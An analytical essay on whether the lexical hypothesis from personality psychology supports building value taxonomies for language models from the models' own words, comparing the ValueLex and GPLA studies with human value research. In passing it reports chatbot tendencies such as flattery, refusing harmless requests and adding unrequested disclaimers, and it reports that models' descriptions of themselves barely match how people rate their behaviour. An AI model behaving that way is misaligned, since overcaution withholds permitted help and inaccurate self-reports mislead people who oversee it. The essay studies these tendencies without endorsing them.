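# Whether the lexical hypothesis can justify value taxonomies for machines

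## The lexical hypothesis and how values are sorted by their words

The lexical hypothesis, from personality psychology, is the claim that the differences between people that matter to a community end up as words in its language, so a dictionary roughly records what the community has found worth noticing about its members. Psychologists have used that record since the 1930s to sort human character into a handful of dimensions, and later to sort human values, the things people hold important. Since 2024 some researchers have done the same with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, starting from words and answers that the models write. *Beyond Human Norms* (Biedma, Yi and colleagues, 2024) arrives at three main dimensions of machine values, and *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) arrives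 at five. Are researchers justified in using a method based on how people talk about people to say what values machines have?

### The hypothesis and its history

The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that characteristics important to a group of people eventually enter the group's language. The second is that the more important a characteristic is, the more likely the language is to have a single word for it rather than a phrase. The best-known modern statement, in Lewis Goldberg's *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits*, combines the two by claiming that the individual differences that matter most in "human transactions" will become single words in some or all languages. The words are supposed to come from dealings in which it helps to know whether the other person is lazy or keeps promises.

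According to Saucier and Goldberg (2001), in *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors*, words appear for attributes that people see as worthy of notice, and frequent use keeps those words alive. On this account, we can tell that an attribute is important when many languages have a word for it or when one language has many near-synonyms for it. Saucier and Goldberg caution that words for persons refer to what others can observe, so the method describes people but does not necessarily explain why they are that way.

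Francis Galton made the first attempt to count the English words for character in 1884. He sampled the pages of a dictionary and estimated that there were at least a thousand, each with its own shade of meaning but overlapping heavily with others. Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert made a more thorough count in 1936, taking 17,953 terms for personality or behaviour from the roughly 400,000 entries in an unabridged Webster's. They classed only 4,504 of these as names of traits; the rest were passing moods, judgements of a person's worth, and miscellaneous terms. The sorting was unreliable, since independent judges agreed only about 47% of the time. *The lexical approach to personality* (John, Angleitner and Ostendorf, 1988) traces the history of the field from this list to Raymond Cattell, who reduced the trait terms to 35 variables in the 1940s and believed he had found at least a dozen dimensions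 in them.

Other researchers who reanalysed Cattell's variables could replicate only five factors. These became the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, and a fifth that psychologists have called culture, intellect or openness to experience. Goldberg recounts that most of the model's defenders, himself included, first tried to replace it. The lexical hypothesis owes much of its standing to the five-factor result, though critics dispute how well it holds even among people.

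### The four steps

Ye and colleagues describe the usual procedure, the psycholexical method, in four steps, and the history of English trait words illustrates each step.

The researcher first collects words, mostly from dictionaries and thesauruses. A language has a limited number of single words for personality, so Saucier and Goldberg argue that a researcher can claim a selection of them represents the whole. This is harder to claim for questionnaire sentences about personality, because anyone can invent more of them without limit and no selection is obviously a fair sample.

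Researchers then prune the list to remove synonyms, ambiguous terms and words few people know. In the 1960s, Warren Norman began with 18,125 English terms, threw out pure evaluations along with physical and medical words, and set aside temporary states and social roles, which left roughly 2,800 stable traits. Goldberg cut these to 1,710 and later to 540, about 3% of the original list. Each cut required someone to judge what counted as a trait.

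In the third step, people rate themselves or others they know on each surviving word. In a study of values, they rate how important each word is as a guiding principle in their lives. L. L. Thurstone used a cruder form of rating in an early study of traits. He gave sixty adjectives to 1,300 raters, and each rater thought of one acquaintance and underlined every adjective they might use to describe that person in conversation.

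Finally, the researcher computes which words correlate across raters and how few dimensions are needed to explain the pattern. Thurstone found that five were enough for his sixty adjectives. This was fewer than he had expected, and he never followed up on the finding.

### The arithmetic with four words

Suppose a few hundred people rate how important honesty, fairness, adventure and boldness are to them. The correlation between two words measures how closely their ratings rise and fall together from rater to rater. It is 1 when the ratings plotted against each other form a rising straight line, −1 when they form a falling one, and 0 when they have no straight-line relation. Suppose also that honesty and fairness correlate at 0.8, as do adventure and boldness, and that each word in the first pair has a correlation of 0 with each word in the second.

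Put each word's ratings on a common scale with a mean of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The four words then carry a total variance of 4. A component is a weighted sum of the ratings, with weights whose squares add up to 1, chosen so that its own variance is as large as possible. That variance is its eigenvalue. Adding honesty to fairness and dividing by √2 gives

(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8) / 2 = 1.8

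and no other choice of weights does better. Adventure plus boldness, divided by √2, gives a second component with the same eigenvalue of 1.8, uncorrelated with the first. What is left over is the disagreement inside each pair. Honesty minus fairness has a variance of only (1 + 1 − 1.6) / 2 = 0.2, and so does adventure minus boldness. The four eigenvalues add up to 4, as they must, and the first two cover 3.6 of it, or 90%. A common rule of thumb keeps the components whose eigenvalue is above 1, meaning those that carry more than a single word's worth of variance. Here it keeps two.

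A loading is the correlation between a word and a component. Honesty's loading on the first component is √0.9, or about 0.95. The square of the loading, 0.9, is the share of the variance in honesty ratings that the component accounts for.

There is one complication. Because the two large eigenvalues are equal, nothing in the data favours these two axes over any other pair at right angles in the same plane. A computer could just as well return the axes in the left half of this table, where every word loads on everything:

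| Value word | Before rotation: first | Before rotation: second | After rotation: first | After rotation: second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honesty | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0 |
| fairness | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0 |
| adventure | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.95 |
| boldness | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.95 |

A two-component solution fits the ratings equally well however its axes are rotated. Researchers therefore look for a rotation in which each word loads heavily on one component and hardly at all on the other, which makes the components easier to interpret. They then have to choose a name for each component themselves. If honesty and fairness load on the same one, a researcher might call it "integrity" or "justice".

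Factor analysis is closely related to this procedure, but components summarise all the variance in the ratings, while factors account only for the variance the words share and treat the rest as specific to each word. In the example, if both words of a pair load equally, the factor loadings are √0.8, about 0.89. Ye and colleagues compute components, and Biedma and colleagues compute factors.

The arithmetic has two limits. First, if the researcher had dropped adventure and boldness while pruning, the second dimension would have disappeared, and nothing in the output would have shown that it was missing. Second, the method finds the dimensions on which respondents differ, so it can't detect a value they all hold equally strongly. If every rater had given honesty the top mark, honesty would have had no variance, could not have correlated with anything, and would have belonged to no component.

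### Traits and values

The Big Five are dimensions of traits, which describe what someone is like, whereas values are what someone holds important. Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi illustrate the difference with creativity in *Personality Traits and Personal Values*. A creative person does creative things, while someone who values creativity thinks it matters and would like to be creative, but may never produce anything. The researchers pooled 60 studies that had measured both the Big Five and values, and found consistent but generally not large relations between the two. The lexical method's success with traits is therefore weak evidence that it will work as well with values.

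The hypothesis was first made for traits, partly because they are easier to observe than values. Neighbours can see whether a man is generous, and they need a word for it when they warn or reassure one another about him. They would mostly have to learn from him that he values generosity but seldom acts on it. People are described mainly with adjectives, which distinguish one member of a kind from another, while values are named at least as readily by nouns such as justice, security and faith. Psychologists also tended to keep traits and values apart. In the 1930s, Allport took care to remove value items from his studies of personality.

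Researchers disagree about whether the study of values draws on the lexical hypothesis. Parks-Leduc and colleagues write that traits and values share a common heritage in it. Biedma and colleagues, who apply the hypothesis to machines, say that research on human values does not rely on it and derives its values from theory. This is true of Shalom Schwartz's theory, the most widely used theory of values, but not of the whole field, because several groups have taken value words from dictionaries and run all four steps on them.

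### Value words in several languages

In 2002, Aavik and Allik selected 560 value-related Estonian words from a dictionary, cut the list to 78, and had people rate themselves on it. A principal-component analysis produced six factors: benevolence, self-enhancement, broadmindedness, hedonism, conservatism and self-realization. The factors were correlated, and all six loaded on a single broader dimension.

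Renner's German study was larger, and he analyzed nouns and adjectives separately. He drew 383 nouns and 299 adjectives from a German lexicon, and 456 respondents rated them as guiding motives in life. The nouns gave five factors, which he called balance, intellectualism, conservatism, salvation and profit. The adjectives gave four similar factors, without conservatism. Both analyses used the same language and respondents, so whether conservatism appeared depended on the part of speech.

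Renner and Myambo followed the same plan in *The Arabic Language and Contemporary Egyptian National Values*. Four Egyptian raters extracted 327 value nouns from a dictionary, and 773 students at the American University in Cairo rated them. The six resulting factors were nobility and compassion, discipline, advancement, self-actualization, belief and commitment, and counter-culture. Together they explained 29.4% of the variance, compared with 90% in the tidy example above, so most of the differences between students' ratings lay outside the six dimensions. A focus group of seven current and former students named and interpreted the factors, so at least that step was done by people who know the culture.

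De Raad and colleagues have since carried the comparison across three languages at once: Dutch, Austrian German and Spanish.

The dimensions differ from study to study. Religion has its own factor in German and, judging by its name, in Arabic, but not in Estonian. Hedonism is a factor only in Estonian, and no other study has a factor resembling the Egyptian counter-culture. It is hard to say how much of this reflects the cultures, because the word lists differed in length and part of speech, the Cairo raters were students at one university, and each team chose its own labels. Saucier and Goldberg make the same complaint about trait research, where factor analyses with different words and raters are difficult to compare. The human studies therefore provide a repeatable procedure, but no agreed set of value dimensions against which to check a machine's.

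### Schwartz's circle

The main rival starts from theory. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He derives ten of them from three requirements that he takes to be universal: the needs of individuals as organisms, the demands of coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for instance, comes from the last two, since people who never check an impulse that might hurt others cannot cooperate for long or hold a group together. In order around the circle the ten are:

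| Value | Goal | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | understanding and protection for all people and for nature | self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | the welfare of people one is often in contact with | self-transcendence |
| Tradition | respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | conservation |
| Conformity | restraint of whatever would upset others or break their expectations | conservation |
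| Security | safety and stability of society, relationships and self | conservation |
| Power | status, and control over people and resources | self-enhancement |
| Achievement | personal success by social standards | self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | pleasure for oneself | between self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | excitement, novelty and challenge | openness to change |
| Self-direction | independent thought and action | openness to change |

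Self-direction completes the circle, next to universalism. The farther apart two values are on the circle, the more their motives conflict. People who pursue personal success often get in the way of others who need their help, so achievement is opposite benevolence. Success also tends to bring status, so achievement is next to power. Of the four groups, self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence, and openness to change opposes conservation.

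This arrangement makes the theory testable. If an attitude correlates most strongly with one value and least with another, its correlations with the other eight should decline steadily around the circle in both directions. A list of independent factors implies no such order. Schwartz reports evidence for the structure from samples in 67 nations. In 18 countries, local researchers also added values they thought the survey had missed, and these grouped with the existing ten.

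The lexical results partly fit Schwartz's circle. In the Estonian study, the six factors corresponded only moderately to his categories, although the same two broad oppositions appeared at the higher level. In the German study, conservatism, salvation and profit correlated moderately with his domains. Schwartz and De Raad have argued in print over which of the two starting points is better.

The phrase "lexical approach" can mislead, because some researchers use it for work that begins with Schwartz's ten values. Chen and Ye (2025), in *From Affect to Values*, translated an English dictionary of 1,068 words already sorted under those values into Chinese, then counted the words in people's writing to measure the writers' values. They justify this with a version of the lexical hypothesis, that more significant characteristics are more likely to be expressed in language. But the ten categories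 were fixed before any words were examined, so counting words could not have added another category.

### From persons to language models

The lexical method has been applied to more than individual people before. Chapman, Reeves and Chapin (2018), in *A Lexical Approach to Identifying Dimensions of Organizational Culture*, used it to study employers. They reasoned that because organizations play a large part in people's lives, the words people use to tell one firm from another should have entered the language. They began with 1,761 adjectives, collected descriptions from current employees of several hundred organizations, and found nine factors, including innovative, dominant, friendly and traditional. They avoided asking anyone to imagine the company as a person, since that could have influenced the choice of words. The descriptions still came from people, in a language people had made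 for their own dealings, whereas in the studies of machine values, the models under study produce the words.

A model's way of speaking depends on how its developers trained it, which they do in two stages. They first train a neural network to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives in a voice that fits. It may follow a question with three more questions, as an exam paper would. In the second stage, post-training, developers show the model examples of requests with good answers (instruction tuning), and then adjust it towards the answers that human or automated judges prefer (preference training). The model reliably responds as a helpful assistant with a steady manner only after this second stage. Biedma and colleagues compared models from both stages. Ye and colleagues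 chose instruction-tuned models because these are the ones relevant to products the public uses, so every model whose values they measured had already learned to answer as an assistant.

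## The case for building a machine value taxonomy from models' own words

Most researchers who study what language models value either give them questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people or score their answers on human categories. The case for starting from a model's own words begins with doubts about whether these methods capture what the model values. Biedma and colleagues give the example of a model whose answer was that sanctity is not important to it, because it has no inherent sacredness, but that accuracy, objectivity and respect are. Sanctity is one of the five categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a widely used account of human moral judgement. A researcher working from that theory would have recorded a low score for sanctity and nothing about accuracy.

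### What human questionnaires may miss

Any fixed set of categories limits what a study can find. For example, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) put 242 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of attitudes, to models in 625 contexts. Each question counts for or against one or more of Schwartz's ten values, and a weighted sum turns a model's answers into ten scores. These scores make it easy to compare models with people, as the researchers intended. But if a model cared most about admitting when it is unsure, this would appear as some mixture of universalism, security and Schwartz's other values.

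Evidence also suggests that human questionnaires work differently on language models than on people. If a questionnaire measures extraversion, the answers to its extraversion questions should correlate more with one another than with the answers about neuroticism. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), the factors found in people fit language models' answers poorly, and the dimensions that do appear look little like human ones. Value questionnaires have similar problems. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues write in *Personality Without Persons?* (2026) that it remains unclear whether personality inventories apply to language models at all, even though people already use them to compare systems.

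None of this proves that the human categories are wrong for machines, because the questionnaire format could be at fault. *From Prompts to Constructs* also describes a method that scores free text instead of questionnaire answers, and with this method the models' value profiles largely reproduced Schwartz's circle.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, kept the questionnaire format but wrote 300 new items about things chatbots are known for, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. The 25 models answered every item 30 times, and their answers gave five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. None of these correlated significantly with the Big Five after correction for multiple comparisons, but the largest correlation was 0.53, and a test with only 25 models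 can miss a moderate correlation. Still, this is fairly good evidence that models differ from one another in ways that human inventories do not measure, although the factors describe conversational habits more than values.

Researchers had the same worry about voice assistants before chatbots were common. *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents* points out that openness may matter less for a machine, and that people describe assistants with words like "logical" and "robotic", which may need dimensions of their own. Using the psycholexical method, the team collected 349 adjectives from a survey, a laboratory study and online reviews, and 744 people rated them. The Big Five did not describe the results adequately, and the team proposed ten dimensions instead. The lexical hypothesis applies here almost in its ordinary form, since people talk about Alexa and need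 words for what it is like. Biedma et al. and Ye et al. go further by taking both the words and the data from the machines.

### Values in the training text

Biedma and colleagues hold that a model gets its beliefs, traits and preferences only from its training data, where words such as fairness, justice and efficiency already carry values. People, by contrast, get their values from their needs, their upbringing and their dealings with others, and language records some of the result. If text is a model's only source, any values it has must have reached it through words, so its own words should be a good place to look for them.

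Models absorb the structure of trait words. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* applied a close relative of the component analysis described earlier to the probabilities that a model assigns to adjectives describing people, without giving the model a questionnaire. The first five dimensions corresponded to the Big Five and explained 74.3% of the variance. Using these dimensions to assess personality was up to 21% more accurate than asking a model for the scores directly.

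But a model can know how trait words go together without having the traits, just as a novelist can know which vices accompany one another without having any of them. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) makes a similar distinction between research that recovers personality from text and research that treats the model itself as the subject. The argument from training text therefore needs the further premise that what a model has learned about value words also shapes what it writes when it answers for itself.

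Ye and colleagues also argue that theories such as Schwartz's depend on the theorist's preconceptions, cover too little, and cannot adapt to new contexts. A researcher who starts from the models' output does not have to decide in advance which values are possible. Psychologists who study human value words had made similar criticisms, which Schwartz largely dismissed in *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures* (2017). But the criticisms are stronger when applied to machines, because Schwartz derived his ten values from the needs of living people and their groups, and it is not obvious that a language model has any such needs.

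The lexical approach requires fewer assumptions than a questionnaire in one respect. Researchers using either method must assume that a model has values and that its words reveal them, but those using a questionnaire must also assume that it has the right categories.

### Two versions of the hypothesis

Biedma and colleagues assume that the important values of language models are "encapsulated into single words in their internal parameter space". A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Ye and colleagues rely on the principle that "all salient values are captured in language". Both teams call their assumption the lexical hypothesis (Ye and colleagues say "psycho-lexical"), but they make different claims.

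The first claim is about the inside of a neural network, so it could be false even if every human language had a word for every important value. A researcher would have to look for such words among the parameters to test it directly, but Biedma and colleagues collect ordinary text written by the models.

The second claim is about language, and a value can satisfy it without having its own word. This is closer to the hypothesis that psychologists use, although "all salient values" is bolder than Goldberg's claim about the most important differences between people. To apply it to machines, Ye and colleagues must also assume that what is salient for a model will show up in the text it produces. If a model often advised people to enjoy themselves but never used a word like "pleasure" or "hedonism", that would fit Ye and colleagues' version of the hypothesis but would not support Biedma and colleagues'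 version.

Biedma and colleagues overlook the Estonian, German and Arabic studies when they write that research on human values does not rely on the lexical hypothesis. This matters because they compare their machine taxonomy with Schwartz's values and Moral Foundations Theory, both of which began from theory. Any differences could therefore come from the machines or from the method. A human taxonomy made from value words would have been a fairer comparison.

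### ValueLex

Biedma and colleagues call their method ValueLex. They began with more than 30 models, including versions of GPT, LLaMA 2, Mistral and Baichuan, and turned each into several model subjects, 525 in total, by varying two settings. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely next word, and top-p restricts the choice to the most likely words whose probabilities add up to a given share. For example, GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0.7 would be a different subject from GPT-3.5 at 0.5.

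Biedma and colleagues used 15 prompts to ask the subjects directly for the words that describe their values. They avoided rating scales because nobody had designed an inventory for machines and because models' ratings are noisy. They used matching rules and GPT-4 to pick out the value words from the answers and found 43,884, or about 84 per subject. Only 197 were distinct, so each appeared more than 200 times on average.

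In human studies, people rate every word on the list, whereas in ValueLex, Biedma and colleagues collect no ratings and compute which words tend to appear in the same answers. If answers that mention accuracy usually mention efficiency too, but seldom kindness, then accuracy and efficiency will tend to fall into the same factor. The researchers use eigenvalues to decide how many main dimensions to keep. They publish the correlations among their final categories but no loadings, so readers cannot tell how strongly any word belongs to its category.

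The researchers then regroup the words by meaning. They convert each word into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters. It assigns each word to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its words, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. Finally, the researchers have GPT-4 name the clusters, to keep their own biases out of the names.

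This grouping by meaning is the step furthest from the psycholexical method. In a human study, honesty and fairness belong together if people who rate one highly also rate the other highly. Embeddings group them because the words are used in similar ways, whatever the models value. Some evidence suggests that this is a poor substitute. *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits* (2025) applied k-means to embeddings of 2,818 trait adjectives. The result was organised around negativity and seemed to reflect basic features of the words, so the paper reported only weak support for the lexical hypothesis. The same kind of model also did poorly at telling online communities apart, while the Big Five did well. The study used trait words rather than value words, and ValueLex also uses co-occurrence, but its published taxonomy does not show how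 much of the structure comes from each step.

The taxonomy has three dimensions with two parts each:

| Dimension | Part | Examples of value words |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Self-Competent | accuracy, improvement, completeness, knowledge |
| Competence | User-Oriented | helpful, factual, cooperativeness, informative |
| Character | Social | friendliness, empathetic |
| Character | Idealistic | altruism, patriotism, environmentalism, freedom |
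| Integrity | Professional | confidentiality, explainability, accessibility |
| Integrity | Ethical | unbiased, justice |

Biedma and colleagues find similarities between their categories and Schwartz's values. Competence resembles achievement and power, and Character resembles benevolence and universalism. Integrity partly resembles conformity, tradition and security, but they regard its emphasis on professional standards as more specific to language models.

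They also claim that the three dimensions do not inherently conflict, unlike values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. A person who pursues success may have less time for friends, but a model can be both accurate and kind. They suggest this is because models have no personal motivations or social life.

The claim is plausible for accuracy and kindness, but the method was unlikely to detect any conflict. Schwartz's values conflict when acting on one makes it harder to act on another, and a model that lists its values never has to choose between them. Biedma and colleagues' own measurements are also evidence against the claim. They had models complete 50 sentences with openings such as "My greatest worry is", and GPT-4 scored the endings on each dimension. Larger models scored higher on Competence and slightly lower on the other dimensions, which Biedma and colleagues describe as a possible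 trade-off in priorities.

### GPLA

Ye and colleagues changed nearly every step. Their method, the Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach (GPLA), takes its value words mainly from what models write about subjects other than values. They used four collections of model output: ValueBench, which contains answers to people's requests for advice; a collection from Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), a method that Ye, Xie and colleagues had developed for measuring values in free text; BeaverTails, a dataset for AI safety research; and the list of words from ValueLex.

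| Collection | Values found | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|
| ValueBench | 37,526 | 330 |
| GPV | 62,762 | 361 |
| ValueLex | 5,151 | 745 |
| BeaverTails | 21,968 | 395 |
| Together | 127,407 | 1,183 |

Every study except ValueLex, which had ready-made words, used two language models to find the values. The first broke the text into short statements that express a value, such as "Belief in following one's heart and pursuing joyful projects". The second, Kaleido, named the values behind each statement. In an earlier test of Kaleido, all three human annotators accepted 91% of the values it suggested.

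Ye and colleagues then removed near-duplicates. When two values overlapped heavily in wording or meaning, the researchers kept the more frequent one because they assumed that people and models mention important values more often. This reduced the 1,183 distinct values to 123.

The ValueLex words make up 4% of all the values found but as many as 63% of the distinct ones before filtering. Rare words were the most likely to be dropped in favor of a more frequent near-synonym, so the ValueLex share of the final 123 may be much smaller. Even so, the two taxonomies do not have independent sources. It is unclear why Ye and colleagues count 745 distinct values in ValueLex when Biedma and colleagues report 197.

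To show that 123 values are enough, Ye and colleagues looked for them in 512 real conversations between people and chatbots. They found at least six in every conversation and 47.6 on average, while Schwartz's ten values covered only 93% of the conversations. But a list of 123 will almost always cover more than a list of ten, and a detector that finds about 48 different values in an average conversation probably counts values quite loosely.

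Ye and colleagues created 693 model subjects by combining 33 models with 21 steering prompts. Most of the prompts tell the model to answer as an assistant that desires a particular human value. The researchers considered temperature changes too weak to produce subjects with really different values.

The subjects then answered 123 requests for advice on questions like whether to choose a career one loves or one that pays well. Each request was written with a different value in mind. GPV scored the answers for all 123 values, so a subject's advice about careers could affect its honesty score. The resulting table of 693 rows and 123 columns has the same form as the ratings in a human lexical study, except that a language model assigned the scores.

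### Why ask indirectly?

Ye and colleagues give two reasons from psychology for not asking about values directly. People tend to report values that others approve of, and they may not recognise some of their own values until a situation brings them out. The researchers add that models' self-reports have proved unreliable, and that ValueLex's word list lacks some of the values that appear in advice.

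Contreras's results support the distrust of self-reports. Besides the questionnaire, Contreras collected 2,500 ordinary answers from the same 25 models. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of them, and three language models rated them all. The human and machine raters agreed moderately well about how the models behave, with an average correlation of 0.51, but the models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

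Advice may not be a good measure of a model's values. Ye and colleagues had the question-writing model pose as a human user and avoid questions that would make a model reply that it is only an AI. So an answer that mentions the pleasures of life in a new city is describing the user's pleasures. GPLA measures which values a model brings up and supports when it advises people, and these could differ from the values that guide it when it carries out its own tasks.

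### The five factors

Ye and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the scores. To decide how many components to keep, they plotted the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and looked for the "elbow", the point after which the curve flattens and further components add little. The elbow was at the fifth or sixth component, and they kept five because these were reliable. They also dropped about 30 of the 123 values to get clearer loadings.

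| Factor | Values | Sample loadings | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Responsibility | 43 | equity 0.890, empathy 0.885, teamwork 0.872 | 0.957 |
| Risk-Taking | 24 | challenge 0.812, boldness 0.804, stability −0.701 | 0.919 |
| Rule-Following | 15 | realism 0.708, order 0.694, responsibility 0.682 | 0.842 |
| Self-Competence | 6 | confidence 0.601, impact 0.527, proactivity 0.460 | 0.761 |
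| Rationality | 4 | objectivity 0.705, evidence-based 0.649, logic 0.618 | 0.722 |

Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently the values in a factor rise and fall together, and psychologists usually want at least 0.7. All five factors pass, but alpha also depends on the number of values. If k values have the same variance and an average correlation of r with one another, then

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

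With an average correlation of 0.35, a list of four values has an alpha of 0.68 and a list of 43 values has an alpha of 0.96. The difference between Rationality and Social Responsibility in the last column may therefore come almost entirely from the length of their lists.

Unlike the dimensions of ValueLex, these factors can oppose one another. Social Responsibility, Rule-Following and Rationality correlate positively with each other, and all three correlate negatively with Risk-Taking. When Ye and colleagues fitted the factors to a circle, compatible ones were close together and opposing ones far apart, much as in Schwartz's theory.

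They also measured Schwartz's ten values in the same subjects, and most of the factors closely resemble one of those values. Social Responsibility correlates with benevolence (0.645), Self-Competence with achievement (0.655), and Rule-Following with security (0.624). Risk-Taking seems to match one of Schwartz's two main oppositions, openness to change versus conservation. It correlates positively with the openness values of self-direction (0.595) and stimulation (0.584), and negatively with the conservation values of security (−0.779), conformity (−0.715) and tradition (−0.570).

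Only Rationality has no correlation above 0.5 with any of the ten, and Ye and colleagues interpret this as a difference between machines and people. Rationality is the best candidate in their taxonomy for a factor that a human inventory would miss. But it is also the smallest and least reliable factor, and Renner's earlier study of German nouns found a factor called intellectualism in human values. So a researcher who started with human value words might also have found something like Rationality.

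To check whether the results depended on the questions, Ye and colleagues also measured 17 models with a second, quite different set of prompts. The correlation between each model's two sets of scores averaged 0.87, which shows that most models keep a similar profile from one set of questions to another, though one version of Mistral did not (0.186). This result doesn't establish that the same five factors would emerge if someone repeated the whole analysis with new words and new subjects.

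### How far the two taxonomies agree

Psychologists who study human value words have a standard way of comparing two taxonomies. De Raad, Morales-Vives and Barelds, in *Values in a Cross-Cultural Triangle*, and their co-authors began with 641 Dutch, 496 Austrian and 566 Spanish value words, each rated by several hundred people. They translated the words into English, kept those that two lists had in common, and rotated one set of factors to bring it as close as possible to the other. They then computed congruence coefficients. If a and b are the loadings of the shared words on two factors, the coefficient is

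Σ(a × b) / √(Σa² × Σb²)

and it equals 1 when the loadings are proportional. Contreras treats 0.95 or more as a sign that two factors are equivalent. No one can calculate the coefficient for ValueLex and GPLA from what the two teams published, because there are no loadings for ValueLex.

It is still possible to see where individual words ended up. Nine of the words that Biedma and colleagues give as examples appear in GPLA under the same or nearly the same name:

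| Value word | Dimension in ValueLex | Factor in GPLA | Loading in GPLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| accuracy | Competence | Social Responsibility | 0.485 |
| knowledge | Competence | Social Responsibility | 0.596 |
| efficiency | Competence | Rule-Following | 0.669 |
| reliability | Competence | Rule-Following | 0.598 |
| empathy | Character | Social Responsibility | 0.885 |
| justice | Integrity | Social Responsibility | 0.746 |
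| unbiased | Integrity | Social Responsibility | 0.777 |
| transparency | Integrity | Social Responsibility | 0.708 |
| accessibility | Integrity | Social Responsibility | 0.729 |

The two taxonomies agree less than their labels suggest. GPLA's Social Responsibility includes words from all three ValueLex dimensions, while ValueLex's Competence splits in two. Self-Competent in ValueLex covers accuracy and knowledge, whereas Self-Competence in GPLA covers confidence and recognition, despite their similar names. Risk-Taking has no counterpart among the six parts of ValueLex, although the words Biedma and colleagues collected from models include "creativity", which GPLA places under Risk-Taking.

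The two taxonomies overlap somewhat, since concern for others, fair treatment, and competent, dependable work are prominent in both. Neither has a dimension for religion, which was a separate factor in the German study of human values.

A defender could say that ValueLex's three dimensions and GPLA's five factors are the same structure at different levels of detail. Human taxonomies behave this way to some extent, and *German-Dutch Comparison of Factors of Psycholexically Derived Values* traces the order in which factors emerged across every solution from one factor to eight. But if GPLA's factors were subdivisions of ValueLex's dimensions, each factor should draw its words from a single dimension, and Social Responsibility doesn't. Nine words are too few to settle the matter. Ye and colleagues could test it properly by publishing the three-factor solution for their data.

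The disagreement matters because both teams present their results as the value system of language models in general. If such a system exists and the method discovers it, changing the prompts or scoring should not rearrange the results this much. The Big Five became accepted because different researchers kept finding them, and so far no set of machine values has been found repeatedly in this way.

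Alternatively, each taxonomy may correctly describe how its own subjects differ. The subjects in ValueLex differ by model and sampling settings, while those in GPLA differ by model and steering prompt, and there is no reason to expect the same main differences in both groups. Both taxonomies could then be sound, but each only for its own sample. A developer who wanted to know what a new model values would first have to decide which sample the model resembles.

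### Other taxonomies of 2025 and 2026

GPLA appears to be the only value taxonomy for language models from these two years that rests on the lexical hypothesis. Other researchers also build categories from the bottom up but justify them differently.

*Values in the Wild* (2025) identified 3,307 distinct values in what the assistant Claude said in real conversations with people, and sorted them into five broad groups: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. The researchers defined values as normative considerations relevant to an AI's output and catalogued the ones they found, without arguing that important values become words. Practical and epistemic values account for more than half of all mentions, which fits ValueLex's emphasis on Competence better than it fits GPLA, whose largest factor is about equity and teamwork.

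Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, took their values from people instead. They started with an existing dataset of dilemmas posted on Reddit and selected the 5,728 from four advice forums. They had GPT-4o name the core value behind each option, then grouped the resulting 2,288 values by the similarity of their embeddings, first into 175 clusters, then 33, and finally four: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection. When three models chose between the options, they consistently favoured growth over benevolence.

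Chen and colleagues call their taxonomy bottom-up, but they chose the number of groups themselves, settling on four partly to keep the presentation clear. Two of them then assigned 458 of the values to the four groups by hand, and where they agreed, the clustering matched their judgement 96.7% of the time. This is a good sign that the values fit into the four groups, though they might have fitted into six just as well.

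Contreras's five factors come from correlations between models' answers, so statistically they are closer to a human lexical study than either of these. But Contreras wrote the items around 12 tendencies that alignment and safety researchers had already described, such as flattery and excessive caution, rather than drawing them from a lexicon. This avoids assuming that everything important about a model appears in its vocabulary, but a tendency those researchers had overlooked had little chance of becoming a factor.

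## Whether models meet the conditions the hypothesis sets

According to the lexical hypothesis, people notice differences that affect them, find words for those differences, and keep using the words that prove useful. This requires a population whose members differ, speakers who are affected by the differences, and a vocabulary that those speakers have shaped by talking about the differences. If any of these conditions fails, a list of words may still be worth studying, but the hypothesis is no longer a reason to think that the list covers what matters most.

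### How well the hypothesis holds among people

People meet all three conditions, yet tests of the hypothesis among them have had mixed results. If a language represents important characteristics more strongly, the words for them should have more synonyms and be used more often. *Testing the lexical hypothesis* (Dustin Wood, 2015) tested both predictions with 498 common English words for describing people, which American participants rated for importance. Neither prediction held, according to the summary of his results in *Ubiquitous Personality-Trait Concepts in 13 Diverse and Isolated Languages* (Joshua Wood, Gurven and Goldberg, 2020). But the words rated more important correlated more strongly with other words and were more likely to load highly on a principal component.

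Leising, Scharloth and colleagues (2014), in *What Types of Terms Do People Use When Describing an Individual's Personality?*, got a different result for frequency. They asked German participants to describe people they knew. Among the 624 adjectives this produced, participants more often used the terms for more important characteristics. Describing people one knows is close to the situation the hypothesis is about, so the result deserves some weight. The disagreement matters for GPLA because Ye and colleagues used frequency to choose between overlapping values.

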